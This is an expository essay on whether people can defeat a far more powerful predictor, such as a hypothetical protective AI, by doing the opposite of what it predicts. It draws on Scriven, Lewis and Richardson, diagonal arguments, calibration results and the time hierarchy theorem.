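# Can people defeat a predictor far more powerful than they are by doing the opposite of what it predicts?

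## What it means to predict a person and to defeat the prediction

Philosophers, logicians and game theorists have long argued over whether anyone could reliably predict what a person will do when that person may learn the prediction and act against it. The modern version of the question is about a superintelligent AI, which is far better than any human at reasoning and planning. Suppose such an AI has the job of protecting people, and one person means harm, or is just stubborn and would enjoy proving the AI wrong. Could the AI predict what this person will do once the person knows that such a predictor exists?

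According to an old argument, no predictor of people can be reliable, because anyone who works out what a predictor expects can do something else and make the prediction fail. This works against every predictor. The best-known proof along these lines is in Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965).

The standard reply, which goes back to Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, is that a person cannot repeat the calculation of a predictor with vastly more computing power. Someone who never learns the prediction cannot deliberately do the opposite.

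Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as predicting someone and what counts as escaping the prediction. A very small game is enough to show how these meanings differ.

### Matching pennies

Two players, a predictor and an agent, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and then both show their coins at once. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the agent wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner a penny.

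| | Predictor shows heads | Predictor shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | predictor +1, agent −1 | predictor −1, agent +1 |
| **Agent shows tails** | predictor −1, agent +1 | predictor +1, agent −1 |

Neither side of the coin is worth anything in itself, so the agent cares only about not matching. Real people usually care about other things too. Scriven calls the agent in the pure case "contrapredictive", meaning that the agent values proving the predictor wrong more than anything at stake between the options.

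If the predictor is right in a fraction *a* of the rounds, it wins *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1 pennies per round on average. Blind guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so it wins nothing on average. Either player can hold the predictor's accuracy at 50 per cent by choosing with a fair coin flip, however clever the other player is. With *n* equally likely options instead of two, that accuracy is 1/*n*.

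A long record well above or below 50 per cent means that one player has information about the other. A predictor that scores 80 per cent has information about the agent. If it scores 20 per cent, the agent has information about the predictor, because an agent with no idea what the predictor will show cannot mismatch it four times out of five over a long record.

A short record of correct guesses is very weak evidence that someone can predict. If there are two equally likely options, a single guess is right by luck half the time, while ten in a row are right about once in a thousand tries (1 in 1,024). Scriven does not count a lucky guess as a prediction, because the guesser had no grounds for confidence in it beforehand. Someone with a mysterious knack for guessing right would first need a trial period to establish that the knack is real.

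### Three ways to beat the predictor

The agent can defeat the predictor by making its prediction false. To do this every time, the agent must learn or compute each prediction and then do the opposite, which reduces the predictor's accuracy to zero. This is the defeat most people have in mind when they first hear the argument.

An agent can also prevent the predictor from making any prediction. Suppose the predictor commits itself only when it can prove, from true premises, whether the agent will show heads or tails. The agent completes the same search for proofs before choosing. If it finds a proof that it will show heads, it shows tails, and vice versa. Either proof would therefore have a false conclusion, which true premises do not allow, so the predictor never finds one and never commits itself. It makes no mistake, but it is useless. Scriven thought this case more interesting because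 a forecaster can always keep an ordinary prediction from the person it concerns: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Half a century later, *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir_Nesov (2012), draws the same distinction between predictions that turn out wrong and predictions that are never made.

A predictor can also run out of time before it reaches a prediction. Lewis and Richardson point out that a predictor that has not finished its calculation can only guess blindly, though it may still guess right. If the agent has not finished either, both are guessing.

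Finally, the agent can hold the predictor's accuracy to chance by flipping its own coin, which requires no knowledge of the predictor. This achieves less than falsifying every prediction, and how much less depends on the number of options. Scriven calculates that if surprising the predictor is worth *u* to the agent, knowing the prediction is worth *u*/*n* more than choosing at random among *n* options. The difference is half of *u* in matching pennies, but only one hundredth of *u* for a fugitive with a hundred equally good hiding places, who would therefore gain little by working out where the police expect to look.

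The standard reply works against some of these defeats but not others. An agent that cannot repeat the predictor's calculation cannot deliberately falsify the prediction unless it learns the answer some other way, and it cannot use the proof-searching trick either. It can still flip a coin. Lewis and Richardson say so in a footnote, where they treat randomizing as a separate stratagem that can make an agent as unpredictable as anything else in the world, but no more so. They could set randomizing aside because they were answering a claim about human choice as such, but anyone who wants to know whether a protective AI would work has to consider it.

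### The act, the odds and the harm

A predictor may have to name the exact act, or give the odds of each act, or only say whether harm will result.

Scriven's proof concerns predictions of the exact act, and he notes that it doesn't cover vaguer ones. A predictor can be certain that the agent will choose something, and fairly confident that it will not choose option 100 out of 100. Predictions become safer as they become less specific, but the safest ones seldom contain what anyone wanted to know.

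Odds look safer, because a forecast of "heads 70 per cent of the time" survives any single toss. But an agent that learns of such a forecast can falsify it too, Scriven replies, by showing heads 30 per cent of the time. In general it answers a forecast of *r* per cent with 100 − *r*. The formula has a gap at *r* = 50, where both numbers are the same and the agent has to settle on some other figure. That has a price. An agent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time, just to spite a forecast of half and half, hands 70 per cent accuracy to any predictor that notices the habit and always shows heads. (Unless the agent also knows each guess in advance, in which case it has won already.)

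*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, contrasts two kinds of unpredictability. Nobody can tell when a given radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds precisely. What economists call "Knightian" uncertainty is worse for a predictor that forecasts odds, because there is no reliable way to put probabilities on what may happen. A person who obeys a fair coin is like the atom, because the predictor can't tell what the person will do but still knows the odds. Whether people are ever unpredictable in the Knightian way is a much harder question, and flipping coins doesn't answer it.

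Predicting an outcome can be far easier than predicting the actions that lead to it. Chess is the standard example, used in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A human playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since that would take at least equal skill at chess, but can predict who will win. Here the weaker player makes the prediction, but a strong predictor can also predict an outcome when its opponent's actions are unpredictable. If an AI guarding a building has locked all ten doors, it can predict that nobody will get in without knowing which door a burglar will try, even if the burglar picks one by rolling dice.

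This helps only to the extent that there are enough locks to cover the options. Scriven gives a Cold War example in which the defences are too few. An attacker can bomb one of two cities. The defender's missiles have a 75 per cent chance of stopping the attack if they are all around the right city, but will almost certainly fail if the defender divides them. The defender can do no better than guess which city to protect, which gives a 37.5 per cent chance of stopping the attack. If the attacker adds three more cities to the list of possible targets, the chance falls to 15 per cent. Here the harm depends on the exact act, so a predictor that cannot tell which act is coming cannot reliably prevent the harm. A protective AI would presumably face both kinds of case. The fewer of a person's options it has the resources to cover at once, the more it has to predict.

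### What a predictor needs

Any predictor that works by calculation needs four things. It needs the person's state, which includes what they remember, want and are about to think, or, at the finest level of detail, the physical state of their brain. It needs the person's inputs, which are everything that will reach them between the prediction and the act, such as a phone call, a change in the weather or the result of a coin toss. It needs a model, which is a rule for calculating behaviour from state and inputs. And it needs enough computing time to run the model before the person acts.

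The list is close to that of Lewis and Richardson, who require data, laws, reliable calculation and enough of it. Their "data" covers both state and inputs. It is useful to separate the two because a predictor might know everything about a person at noon and still not know what the person will see at one o'clock.

Each way of defeating a predictor takes away one of the four, sometimes two:

- Noise in the brain, and chaos (the rapid growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state), spoil the predictor's knowledge of the agent's state.
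- A truly random coin is an input that nobody can know in advance. A prediction that leaks out is a stranger input, since the predictor then has to allow for the effect of an answer it has not yet reached.
- A poor model fails even with perfect data. Two computers may hold the same data and make different predictions, Scriven notes, because only one of them has hit on the right generalization.
- An agent that imitates its predictor attacks computing time, because the predictor then has to work through the agent's imitation of the predictor's own work. A secret key, a short random number from which a person computes a long run of random-looking choices, attacks state and time together: the predictor cannot see the key and has no feasible way to calculate it.

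Computing power supplies the last item on the list and probably much of the third, since a powerful enough machine can test many models. It helps much less with the first two, state and inputs. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that some tasks have performance limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and that forecasting the behaviour of a human brain is one of them. The standard reply to the contrarian relies on the predictor's advantage in computing time. Even if that reply is entirely right, state and inputs need a separate argument.

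### Two uses of the word "diagonalization"

The contrarian's trick is called diagonalization, a name that comes from a proof about lists. In 1891 the mathematician Georg Cantor showed that no list, not even an infinite one, can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list of such sequences, we can build a new sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on. If the list opens with 000…, 111… and 010…, the new sequence opens with 101. The new sequence can't be on the list because it differs from every entry in at least one place. If the entries are written in a table, one per row, the changed digits run down the diagonal.

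Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, applied the method to machines. He asked whether some machine could read the description of any other machine and tell whether it would go on printing digits for ever. He supposed that such a tester existed and used it to build a machine that goes through all the machines that pass the test and copies one digit from the output of each. Eventually this machine reaches its own description. If the tester passes it, the machine has to copy a digit of its own that it has not yet written, so it gets stuck. If the tester fails it, the machine skips its own entry and runs for ever. The tester is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

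Turing did not change any digits in this proof because he feared that the shorter version, which does, would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". The textbook version, named the "halting problem" in the 1950s, restores the change. A program uses the tester to check whether it will itself ever stop, then does the opposite. Vladimir_Nesov retells this with the tester as a predictor and the program as an agent, which makes it very similar to a person playing matching pennies.

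Some recent writers use "diagonalize" in the opposite sense. In Habryka's *Diagonalization*, a post about paranoia as a response to more competent enemies, the stronger agent diagonalizes against the weaker one. The stronger agent can predict with little effort everything the weaker one will do, including its attempts to outguess the stronger. It then treats the weaker agent as part of the environment and picks whichever action draws the most useful reaction. In this sense, the predictor in matching pennies would be the one who diagonalizes.

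Vladimir_Nesov objected to this in comments under the post, arguing that modelling another agent is not hostile in itself, since agents that want to cooperate also have to reason about each other. The hostile part is acting contrary to the prediction, which an agent does *to* a predictor. Habryka accepted the word for this narrower move and kept looking for another name for the broader one. Commenters suggested "leveling", from poker, and "yomi", a Japanese word for reading an opponent.

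Nesov's direction agrees with Cantor and Turing, and from here on "diagonalization" always means that the agent computes the prediction and then does the opposite. The comments use the word only for cases where the prediction never gets made. Nesov's own 2012 post also applies it to false predictions, and this wider sense is more convenient.

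## The diagonal argument that every predictor can be defeated

The simplest version of the diagonal argument concerns a program that predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, allows the program unlimited time, memory and past data. The program only has to guess 0 or 1 for every string it reads, including the empty string before the first symbol appears.

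Call the program *p*, and write *p*(101) for its guess after the string 101. From *p* we can build a sequence one symbol at a time:

*x*₁ = 1 − *p*(empty)

*x*₂ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁)

*x*₃ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁*x*₂)

and so on. Subtracting from 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so each symbol is the opposite of the guess, and *p* is wrong at every step for ever. In matching pennies, an agent would do this by running the predictor on the record of play so far, reading off what it is about to show, and showing the other side.

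Take a predictor that always guesses a repeat of the last symbol, and guesses 0 at the start, when there is nothing to repeat. The first five steps go like this:

| Step | Symbols so far | Prediction | Agent's symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor scores zero on 10101…, even though the pattern is simple. Making it learn from its mistakes doesn't help if the agent can run the improved program and do the opposite of each guess. Suppose the programmer adds a rule that after three wrong guesses in a row, the predictor starts guessing the opposite of the last symbol, and after three more wrong guesses, it goes back to repeating the last symbol. The sequence then begins 101111010, and the predictor still gets every symbol wrong.

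Adding more rules of this kind doesn't help. Lewis and Richardson mention that people who first hear the argument often want the predictor to reach a prediction and then reverse it. They answer that the predictor can reverse its prediction as many times as its programmer likes, but if it ever settles on a final one, the agent computes that prediction and does the opposite.

A program that generates the agent's sequence consists of *p* plus a few instructions that feed *p* the sequence so far and flip its prediction, so it is longer than *p* by the same fixed amount for every predictor. Legg concludes that every simple predictor fails completely on some simple sequence.

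### Putnam's learning machine and Dawid's forecaster

The argument is much older than this version. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published it in 1963 as an attack on Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula that would give the degree to which any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the attack. Picture an endless row of objects, each of them either red or not red. If the colours follow a pattern that a computer could generate, such as red at every prime-numbered place, a good formula should eventually give the next colour in the pattern a probability above one half, and keep it there. People must also be able to compute the formula. (Putnam's own condition was a little weaker.)

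No formula can do both. We can build a row of objects that defeats any given formula by computing, at each step, the probability it gives to the next object being red. If that probability is above one half, we make the object some other colour; otherwise we make it red. The row follows a computable pattern, yet the formula never gives the actual next colour a probability above 50 per cent. Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

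Carnap objected that no physicist would take a law about prime-numbered places seriously, so an inductive method need not be able to learn one. This is a fair defence when the predictor faces nature, but a weaker one when it faces a person, who can deliberately choose a strange pattern to defeat the predictor.

Statisticians arrived at the same construction through weather forecasts. A forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no forecasting method is calibrated for every possible run of weather. Suppose the weather responds to the forecast, so that after a forecast of *r* per cent, the true chance of rain is *r* + 50 per cent if *r* is 50 or less, and 100 − *r* per cent if it is more. A forecast of 30 then makes rain 80 per cent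 likely, and a forecast of 70 makes it 30 per cent likely. No forecast equals the chance it produces. Scriven's rule for falsifying odds fails at 50, but this one works there too, because a forecast of 50 makes rain certain.

Oakes was answering a question from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who published a different proof on the next page and concluded from it that "there is no universal algorithm" for learning from data.

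### Why giving odds does not help much

A predictor could instead calculate a probability for each symbol and guess at random with those probabilities. Legg argues that the agent can run the predictor to estimate these probabilities, then choose the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. If the predictor has a 70 per cent chance of guessing heads, the agent shows tails, and the predictor is right 30 per cent of the time. The predictor does best by guessing heads and tails with equal probability, which makes it right 50 per cent of the time.

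Guessing at random does better than zero, because the agent can compute the predictor's odds but not the result of its coin toss. But a predictor that guesses at random to avoid being exploited is no longer predicting what the agent will do.

The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities exactly. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers an agent whose estimates may each be off by as much as one eighth. The agent chooses 1 if it estimates the probability of 1 at one half or less, and 0 otherwise. The symbol it chooses has an actual probability of at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, so the predictor is right at most 62.5 per cent of the time and has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting ten symbols in a row right. If the estimates are accurate to within one hundredth, the agent can hold the predictor to 51 per cent.

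A forecaster can pass one test, calibration, by randomizing. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes an algorithm that computes a definite forecast and then rounds it up or down at random by a tiny amount. This keeps it calibrated on any sequence that cannot depend on how the rounding comes out. Oakes's trick requires knowing which side of 50 the forecast is on, and the rounding hides this when the forecast is close to 50.

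But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to predict the agent's next choice. One who always gives a 50 per cent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated against an agent who alternates heads and tails.

### Scriven's proof about human choice

These results concern endless sequences. Scriven's proof concerns one person making one choice. Philosophers were debating it by May 1963, the month in which a commentator read the remarks in *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964) to a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. The proof needs three conditions:

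1. The agent chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. The agent cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options.
3. The agent knows what information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies about the coming choice before having to choose.

Scriven states the condition about motives as an inequality. The extra value to the agent of doing something unpredicted, *u*, must be greater than the gap in value between the best and the worst option. Suppose that staying in a job is worth 10 to someone, leaving is worth 4, and a surprise is worth 7. If the predictor expects this person to stay, leaving is worth 4 + 7 = 11, more than the 10 for staying, so the person leaves. If a surprise is worth only 5, leaving is worth 9 and the person stays, even after hearing the prediction. Scriven grants that the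 proof does not cover people who value surprise too little, compulsive people, or the reliably benevolent.

The proof works like the proof-searching trick in matching pennies. If the predictor's information implied that the agent would take option A, the agent would draw the same conclusion and choose a different option. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

Scriven's "information" includes general laws, as well as the skills and instruments that turn data into predictions, so the proof covers an experienced doctor's hunch even if the doctor cannot explain it. One odd result concerns a mysterious gadget that predicts people correctly throughout a trial period. Scriven concludes that the instrument, "because it works, now must fail," since the agent also has the information that it works and can use it to falsify the next reading.

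Scriven suggests an experiment to answer the objection that the proof assumes its conclusion, since a person might be unable to do the opposite of what someone who really knew all about them predicted. Someone who knows little about Scriven guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he then turns it the other way. Each blind guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, yet no guess stops him from turning the other way.

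He admits that this is a fairly trivial feat. The experiment makes it very plausible that people can react against a prediction once they know it, but it doesn't support the assumption that they can work out a prediction nobody has told them. Lewis and Richardson went on to attack that assumption.

### "Just predict the opposite" and other objections

Scriven argues that knowing an agent is a contrarian, who always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, seldom lets us predict exactly what the agent will do. If the predictor names option 37 out of 100, an onlooker can be sure only that the agent will take one of the other ninety-nine. This argument doesn't work for matching pennies, where "not heads" means tails. Scriven also argues that if a predictor knows that the agent is a contrarian and has the same information as the predictor, it never reaches a first prediction that it could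 reverse. If the predictor picks an option anyway, without proof, the agent can safely take that option, knowing that the predictor has no good reason to be sure of it.

So someone else would have to reverse the prediction. A third person could watch both players, calculate that the predictor will say heads, and predict tails, knowing that the agent will respond with tails. Scriven replies that this works only if the agent doesn't care about surprising the third person or doesn't know what the third person knows. Otherwise, the agent can try to defeat the third person too.

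But the agent may run out of options. If one forecaster says heads and another says tails, one of them must be right. In general an agent can be sure of defeating only one forecaster fewer than there are options. A fugitive with a hundred hiding places can disappoint ninety-nine detectives who have each named a different place, but not a hundred. (This would not help the police much, since they would have no way to tell beforehand which detective was right.)

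Scriven's reply also concedes that an onlooker can predict everything the agent does, including how the agent will treat the predictor, if the agent lacks the onlooker's information or has never heard of the onlooker. The proof therefore shows only that a choice is unpredictable to anyone whose information the agent shares and can fully work through.

This leads to the objection that someone could always know more than the agent does. Scriven compares his result with Gödel's theorem, roughly, that in any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some sentence can be neither proved nor disproved. A mathematician can add that sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has another such sentence. Likewise, Scriven argues, each gain in knowledge about a person makes new predictions possible, but other predictions become impossible once the person has the same knowledge.

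Psychologists often learn things about people that the people themselves don't know. Scriven argues that this extra knowledge may not bear on the choice at hand, such as whether to bluff in poker. He also argues that whatever one observer can find out, another can too, so the agent could hire observers to learn what the predictor has learned. The second argument is reasonable if both sides hire from the same profession, but much less so if the predictor is far better at observing than anyone the agent could hire.

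Scriven points out that the agent can also lose by overestimating the predictor. Suppose the predictor has only very crude data, which suggest that the agent will show heads. The agent believes it has much better data, which would suggest tails, and therefore shows heads. The predictor wins because it predicted heads from the crude data.

### One agent for each predictor, or one for all of them

Every whole number has another number larger than it, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The two halves of that sentence differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. The claim that every predictor can be defeated hides a similar difference:

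- For every predictor, there is an agent that defeats it.
- There is an agent that defeats every predictor.

Legg's construction proves that for every predictor that is a program and always returns a guess, there is an agent that defeats it. Putnam's argument proves the same for formulas. Scriven, comparing his result with Gödel's, also describes a new obstacle for each new state of knowledge, rather than a single obstacle that remains in all of them.

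Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor, there is some possible agent it cannot predict. They say Scriven wants to show that some possible agent is unpredictable for every possible predictor, which follows only if he also assumes that the predictor and agent can both finish their calculations about each other. They think the ambiguity of ordinary language makes it easy to slip from one claim to the other. A predictor could in principle do enough calculation to predict any given agent, and an agent could in principle do enough to avoid any given predictor, but it does not follow that both could do enough against each other at the same time.

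The predictor from the first table, which we can call Repeat, shows how both of these can be true. The sequence that defeats Repeat is 10101…. Another predictor, Alternate, always guesses the opposite of the last symbol and also guesses 0 first. The same construction produces 11111… as the sequence that defeats it.

| | Agent plays 10101… | Agent plays 11111… |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat** | always wrong | right after the first symbol |
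| **Alternate** | right after the first symbol | always wrong |

Each predictor has an agent that defeats it. But Legg proves that no agent whose choices come from a fixed program can defeat every predictor, because a predictor can run the same program one step ahead and get every choice right.

A single agent with unlimited computing time could defeat each predictor by obtaining its program, running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. But any real agent has limited time before it has to choose, so there will be predictors whose calculation it cannot finish.

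Legg also shows that one predictor can cover many agents, which matters to anyone who has to deal with strangers. For any number *n*, there is a predictor that eventually learns every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate. It runs all those programs side by side, picks one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts whatever that program outputs next. When the sequence departs from that output, it switches to another program. After a finite number of mistakes, it is always right.

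Legg's proof leaves two practical problems unsolved. The predictor must contain the number of those programs that go on producing symbols forever, and Turing's argument rules out any general method for calculating such numbers. There is also no general way to tell when the predictor has made its last mistake. But the proof shows that agents of limited complexity cannot defeat every predictor. Any sequence that defeats this one needs a program of more than *n* bits, and Legg shows that the predictor itself must be about that long, so an agent has to be roughly as complex as the predictor to defeat it. Suwandi likewise notes that the diagonal argument does not rule out a predictor built for a limited class of computable opponents, or for a fixed number of rounds.

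Some sequences defeat every computable predictor at once, but no program can generate them. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) reports a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that every computable forecasting method is miscalibrated on uncountably many of the same sequences. Sterkenburg (2026) recalls in *Solomonoff induction* that Schervish joked that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". People who calculate their choices are under those restrictions unless they have a source of random symbols, which lets them come close to defeating every computable predictor. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) gives a randomized algorithm that, with probability close to one, produces a sequence on which every forecasting program in a broad class is miscalibrated. But this is a form of coin flipping, and it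 doesn't support the idea that people can work out a prediction and do the opposite.

The claim that no predictor of people can be reliable needs the stronger of the two statements, in which the agent comes first. People already exist, with the brains, computers and time that they have, and someone then builds a predictor as powerful as the technology allows. Even if some possible program would defeat this predictor, the program may be far too large for any person to carry out. There are also only finitely many people. If each more powerful predictor could predict everyone whom the weaker ones could, then every predictor would be defeated by someone only if at least one person defeated all of them. The diagonal argument gives no reason to think that such a person exists.

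## Why a weaker agent cannot reproduce the prediction

A person who wants to do the opposite of an unrevealed prediction has to work out the prediction by finishing the predictor's calculation before acting. Scriven took for granted that some possible agent could do this, even against a predictor with all the computing power it needed. Lewis and Richardson call this unstated assumption the "compatibility premise".

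### The compatibility premise

If a predictor fails because its computer is too slow, we learn only that it needed a faster one. To show that a choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven needs a predictor with perfect data, the right laws, error-free arithmetic and enough computing power to finish the calculation. The agent needs all of these too to reproduce the prediction.

Even if both players have perfect data and make no errors, the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. The more the agent calculates before choosing, the more the predictor has to calculate to predict the choice, and vice versa. The compatibility premise is that there is some pair of amounts of calculation with which both players can finish.

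A toy version shows how this can fail. Let *A* be the number of steps the agent can carry out before choosing, and *P* the number the predictor can carry out. Suppose that neither has a short cut, so each must go through every step of the other's calculation and then take one more step to use the result:

predictor finishes only if *P* ≥ *A* + 1

agent finishes only if *A* ≥ *P* + 1

The agent and the predictor can't both finish simulating each other, because each would need at least one more step than the other. If the predictor took *P* steps, the agent would need at least *P* + 1, so the predictor would need at least *P* + 2, which is impossible. Either can overtake the other if it is given more steps. When the agent has 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 can finish. An agent with 1,002 could then defeat that predictor, and a predictor with 1,003 could predict that agent.

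Lewis and Richardson draw two diagrams, with the agent's amount of calculation along the bottom and the predictor's up the side. The first assumes that the premise is true, and it has an area at the upper right where both players finish. The second assumes that the premise is false, so this area is missing and only three outcomes remain:

- The predictor finishes and the agent does not. The agent has no chance to learn the prediction, so the predictor wins.
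- The agent finishes and the predictor does not. The predictor has to guess, and the agent wins by working out the guess and contradicting it.
- Neither finishes. One guess meets another, and either player may win.

They compare this to an arms race, which the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had analysed in a similar way. If each of two countries feels safe only when it has more weapons than the other, the two can never feel safe at the same time.

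One of their reasons for rejecting the premise is that it leads to Scriven's conclusion, which will not persuade anyone who already accepts that conclusion. A stronger reason applies if neither player uses chance. Suppose both finish their calculations without a mistake. The predictor has then correctly calculated what the agent will do, and the agent has correctly calculated the prediction and done something else. The prediction would have to be both right and wrong, which is impossible however few steps the players need, so short cuts cannot make the premise true.

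Lewis and Richardson consider an agent that takes as long as it needs, putting off its choice until it has either copied the prediction or found out that the predictor cannot finish. This agent would defeat any predictor with a fixed limit. They accept that an agent's limit could be as high as anyone likes, but not that an agent could have no limit. If the agent can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then neither stops until it has finished. If one of them did finish, the other would have a fixed amount of work left and would eventually finish too, which would make the compatibility premise true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate for ever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could do this, even in principle.

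Scriven's agent also has a deadline, so it would need unlimited speed, not just unlimited patience. An agent without a deadline that kept calculating forever would never act, and that would serve a protective AI's purpose.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The toy version assumed that nobody has a short cut. The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, does not need this assumption. In words, a computer with sufficiently more time can solve yes-or-no problems that no computer can solve with less. Arora, in *Lecture 3*, a set of notes for a course on computational complexity, gives it in symbols:

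If *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) = o(*g*(*n*)), then DTIME(*f*(*n*)) ⊊ DTIME(*g*(*n*)).

Here *n* is the length of the input, and DTIME(*f*(*n*)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve in at most a constant times *f*(*n*) steps. The "o" means that *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) becomes negligible next to *g*(*n*) as *n* grows. The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more.

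Arora proves a simple case, in which *f*(*n*) is *n* and *g*(*n*) is *n*². He numbers all possible machines and builds a machine D that reads an input containing the number of one of them. D runs that machine on the same input for up to *n*^1.5 steps and, if it answers yes or no, gives the opposite answer. For an input of length 10,000, a machine that takes 10*n* steps needs 100,000, and D allows it a million, so D gets the answer in time to give the opposite one. D never needs more than about 2*n*² steps.

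If the numbered machines are predictors, D is a contrarian agent that defeats every predictor that runs in time proportional to *n*. D has to be slower than these predictors, because if it always finished in time proportional to *n*, it would be one of them, and on some input it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

An agent that wants to defeat only one predictor must choose the opposite of its prediction, so any method of working out the choice also gives the prediction after one extra step. If the predictor is wasteful, the agent can defeat it with less calculation by using a quicker method. But if the predictor already uses the quickest method, the agent needs at least as many steps, apart from the one for reversing the answer.

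The logarithm in the theorem arises because a machine that simulates another has to keep count of the steps. This adds little work, so a predictor that has to go through a person's entire calculation needs only slightly more computing power than the person, provided it has the right data and program.

### What it takes to predict every agent

The same argument gives a lower limit on the time a general predictor needs. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) considers "deciders" that must answer yes or no within *T* steps, where silence counts as no, as when a dog must fight if it has not decided to flee in time. Suppose some method could predict every decider's answer to every question within *T* steps. One of the deciders could then use this method to predict itself and give the opposite answer, still within *T* steps. This is a contradiction, so any general method must sometimes take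 longer than the decision it predicts.

Lloyd measures time in steps, not seconds. If a predictor needs a thousand times as many steps as a person but carries out a million times as many each second, it still finishes a thousand times sooner. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and tells them their decision while they are still struggling to reach it.

Legg measures predictors by the length of their programs. Write *K*(*p*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that does what predictor *p* does. Legg's Lemma 4.2 and Theorem 4.3 together give limits for the simplest predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits:

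*n* − *c* < *K*(*p*) < *n* + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) + *c*′

The lemma gives the upper limit and the theorem gives the lower one. The constants *c* and *c*′ do not depend on *n*. The limits are close together because the logarithmic term adds only about 20 bits for *n* = 1,000.

Legg points out that the lower limit has a counterpart for computing time, because reversing an answer takes almost no computation. If a predictor takes *t* steps per symbol, an agent can defeat it with barely more than *t* steps per symbol. A predictor that can handle all agents up to a given speed must therefore take about as many steps per symbol as the agent that is hardest to predict.

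But a short program can be extremely slow. The predictor in Legg's lemma has to run all 2^(*n*+1) − 1 programs of up to *n* bits. For *n* = 100 this is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs, and a computer that performs 10²¹ operations a second would need about 80 years to carry out one operation of each. A predictor that knows a person's state needs much less computation, because it has only one program to run.

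### What the theorems leave open about one person

These theorems are about the hardest cases. The proof shows only that no method has a short cut to every decision, which is a weaker claim than Lloyd's conclusion that nobody can take a short cut to someone else's decision.

If a person chooses once between heads and tails, either a very short program that prints "heads" or one that prints "tails" will predict the choice correctly. The difficulty is knowing which one, and that can't be worked out from theorems about running times. The time hierarchy theorem, for example, is about infinite families of questions, with inputs that grow without limit.

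Many complicated things are easy to predict. Legg proves that a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn sequences of any complexity, as long as they eventually become all 0s. Similarly, someone might agonize each month over whether to pay the rent, with different arguments every time, and always pay it. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, mention that astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules.

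The physicist Stephen Wolfram suspects that people are not like this, and that the only way to find out what someone will do is to simulate all the details. Krumm and Müller similarly conjecture that a computer must typically go through other computations almost step by step to reproduce their results. They imagine a cook who sometimes makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. If the conjecture holds for him, any computer that correctly predicts his breakfast must represent his thoughts about her in some form. They could not prove the conjecture, and whether it holds may depend on which computer makes the prediction.

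If Wolfram is right, predicting people takes a lot of computation, but this doesn't give them a way to learn the prediction. A predictor with enough computing power can simulate every detail of a person, who still doesn't have time to simulate the predictor.

### A brain against a faster predictor

Suppose a person's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a predictor performs 10²¹. The person thinks for ten minutes before showing a coin. The predictor knows the person's state and inputs, has the right model, and needs one operation for each operation in the brain.

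Operations in ten minutes of thought: 600 × 10¹⁵ = 6 × 10¹⁷

Time the predictor needs: 6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10²¹ = 0.0006 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds

Time the person needs to repeat one second of the predictor's work: 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The predictor performs 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in those 0.6 milliseconds, as many as the person's brain can perform in ten minutes. Repeating the whole prediction would therefore take the person all ten minutes and leave no time to act on it. Even then the person could not repeat it, because spending the ten minutes copying the predictor would change the person's thoughts, and the predictor would have to simulate the copying. This leads back to the two inequalities, which the players cannot both satisfy.

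The predictor could win with less than a million-fold speed advantage, but an advantage that large lets it use a very inefficient simulation. If it has one second to reach an answer, it can perform about 1,700 operations for each one in the brain.

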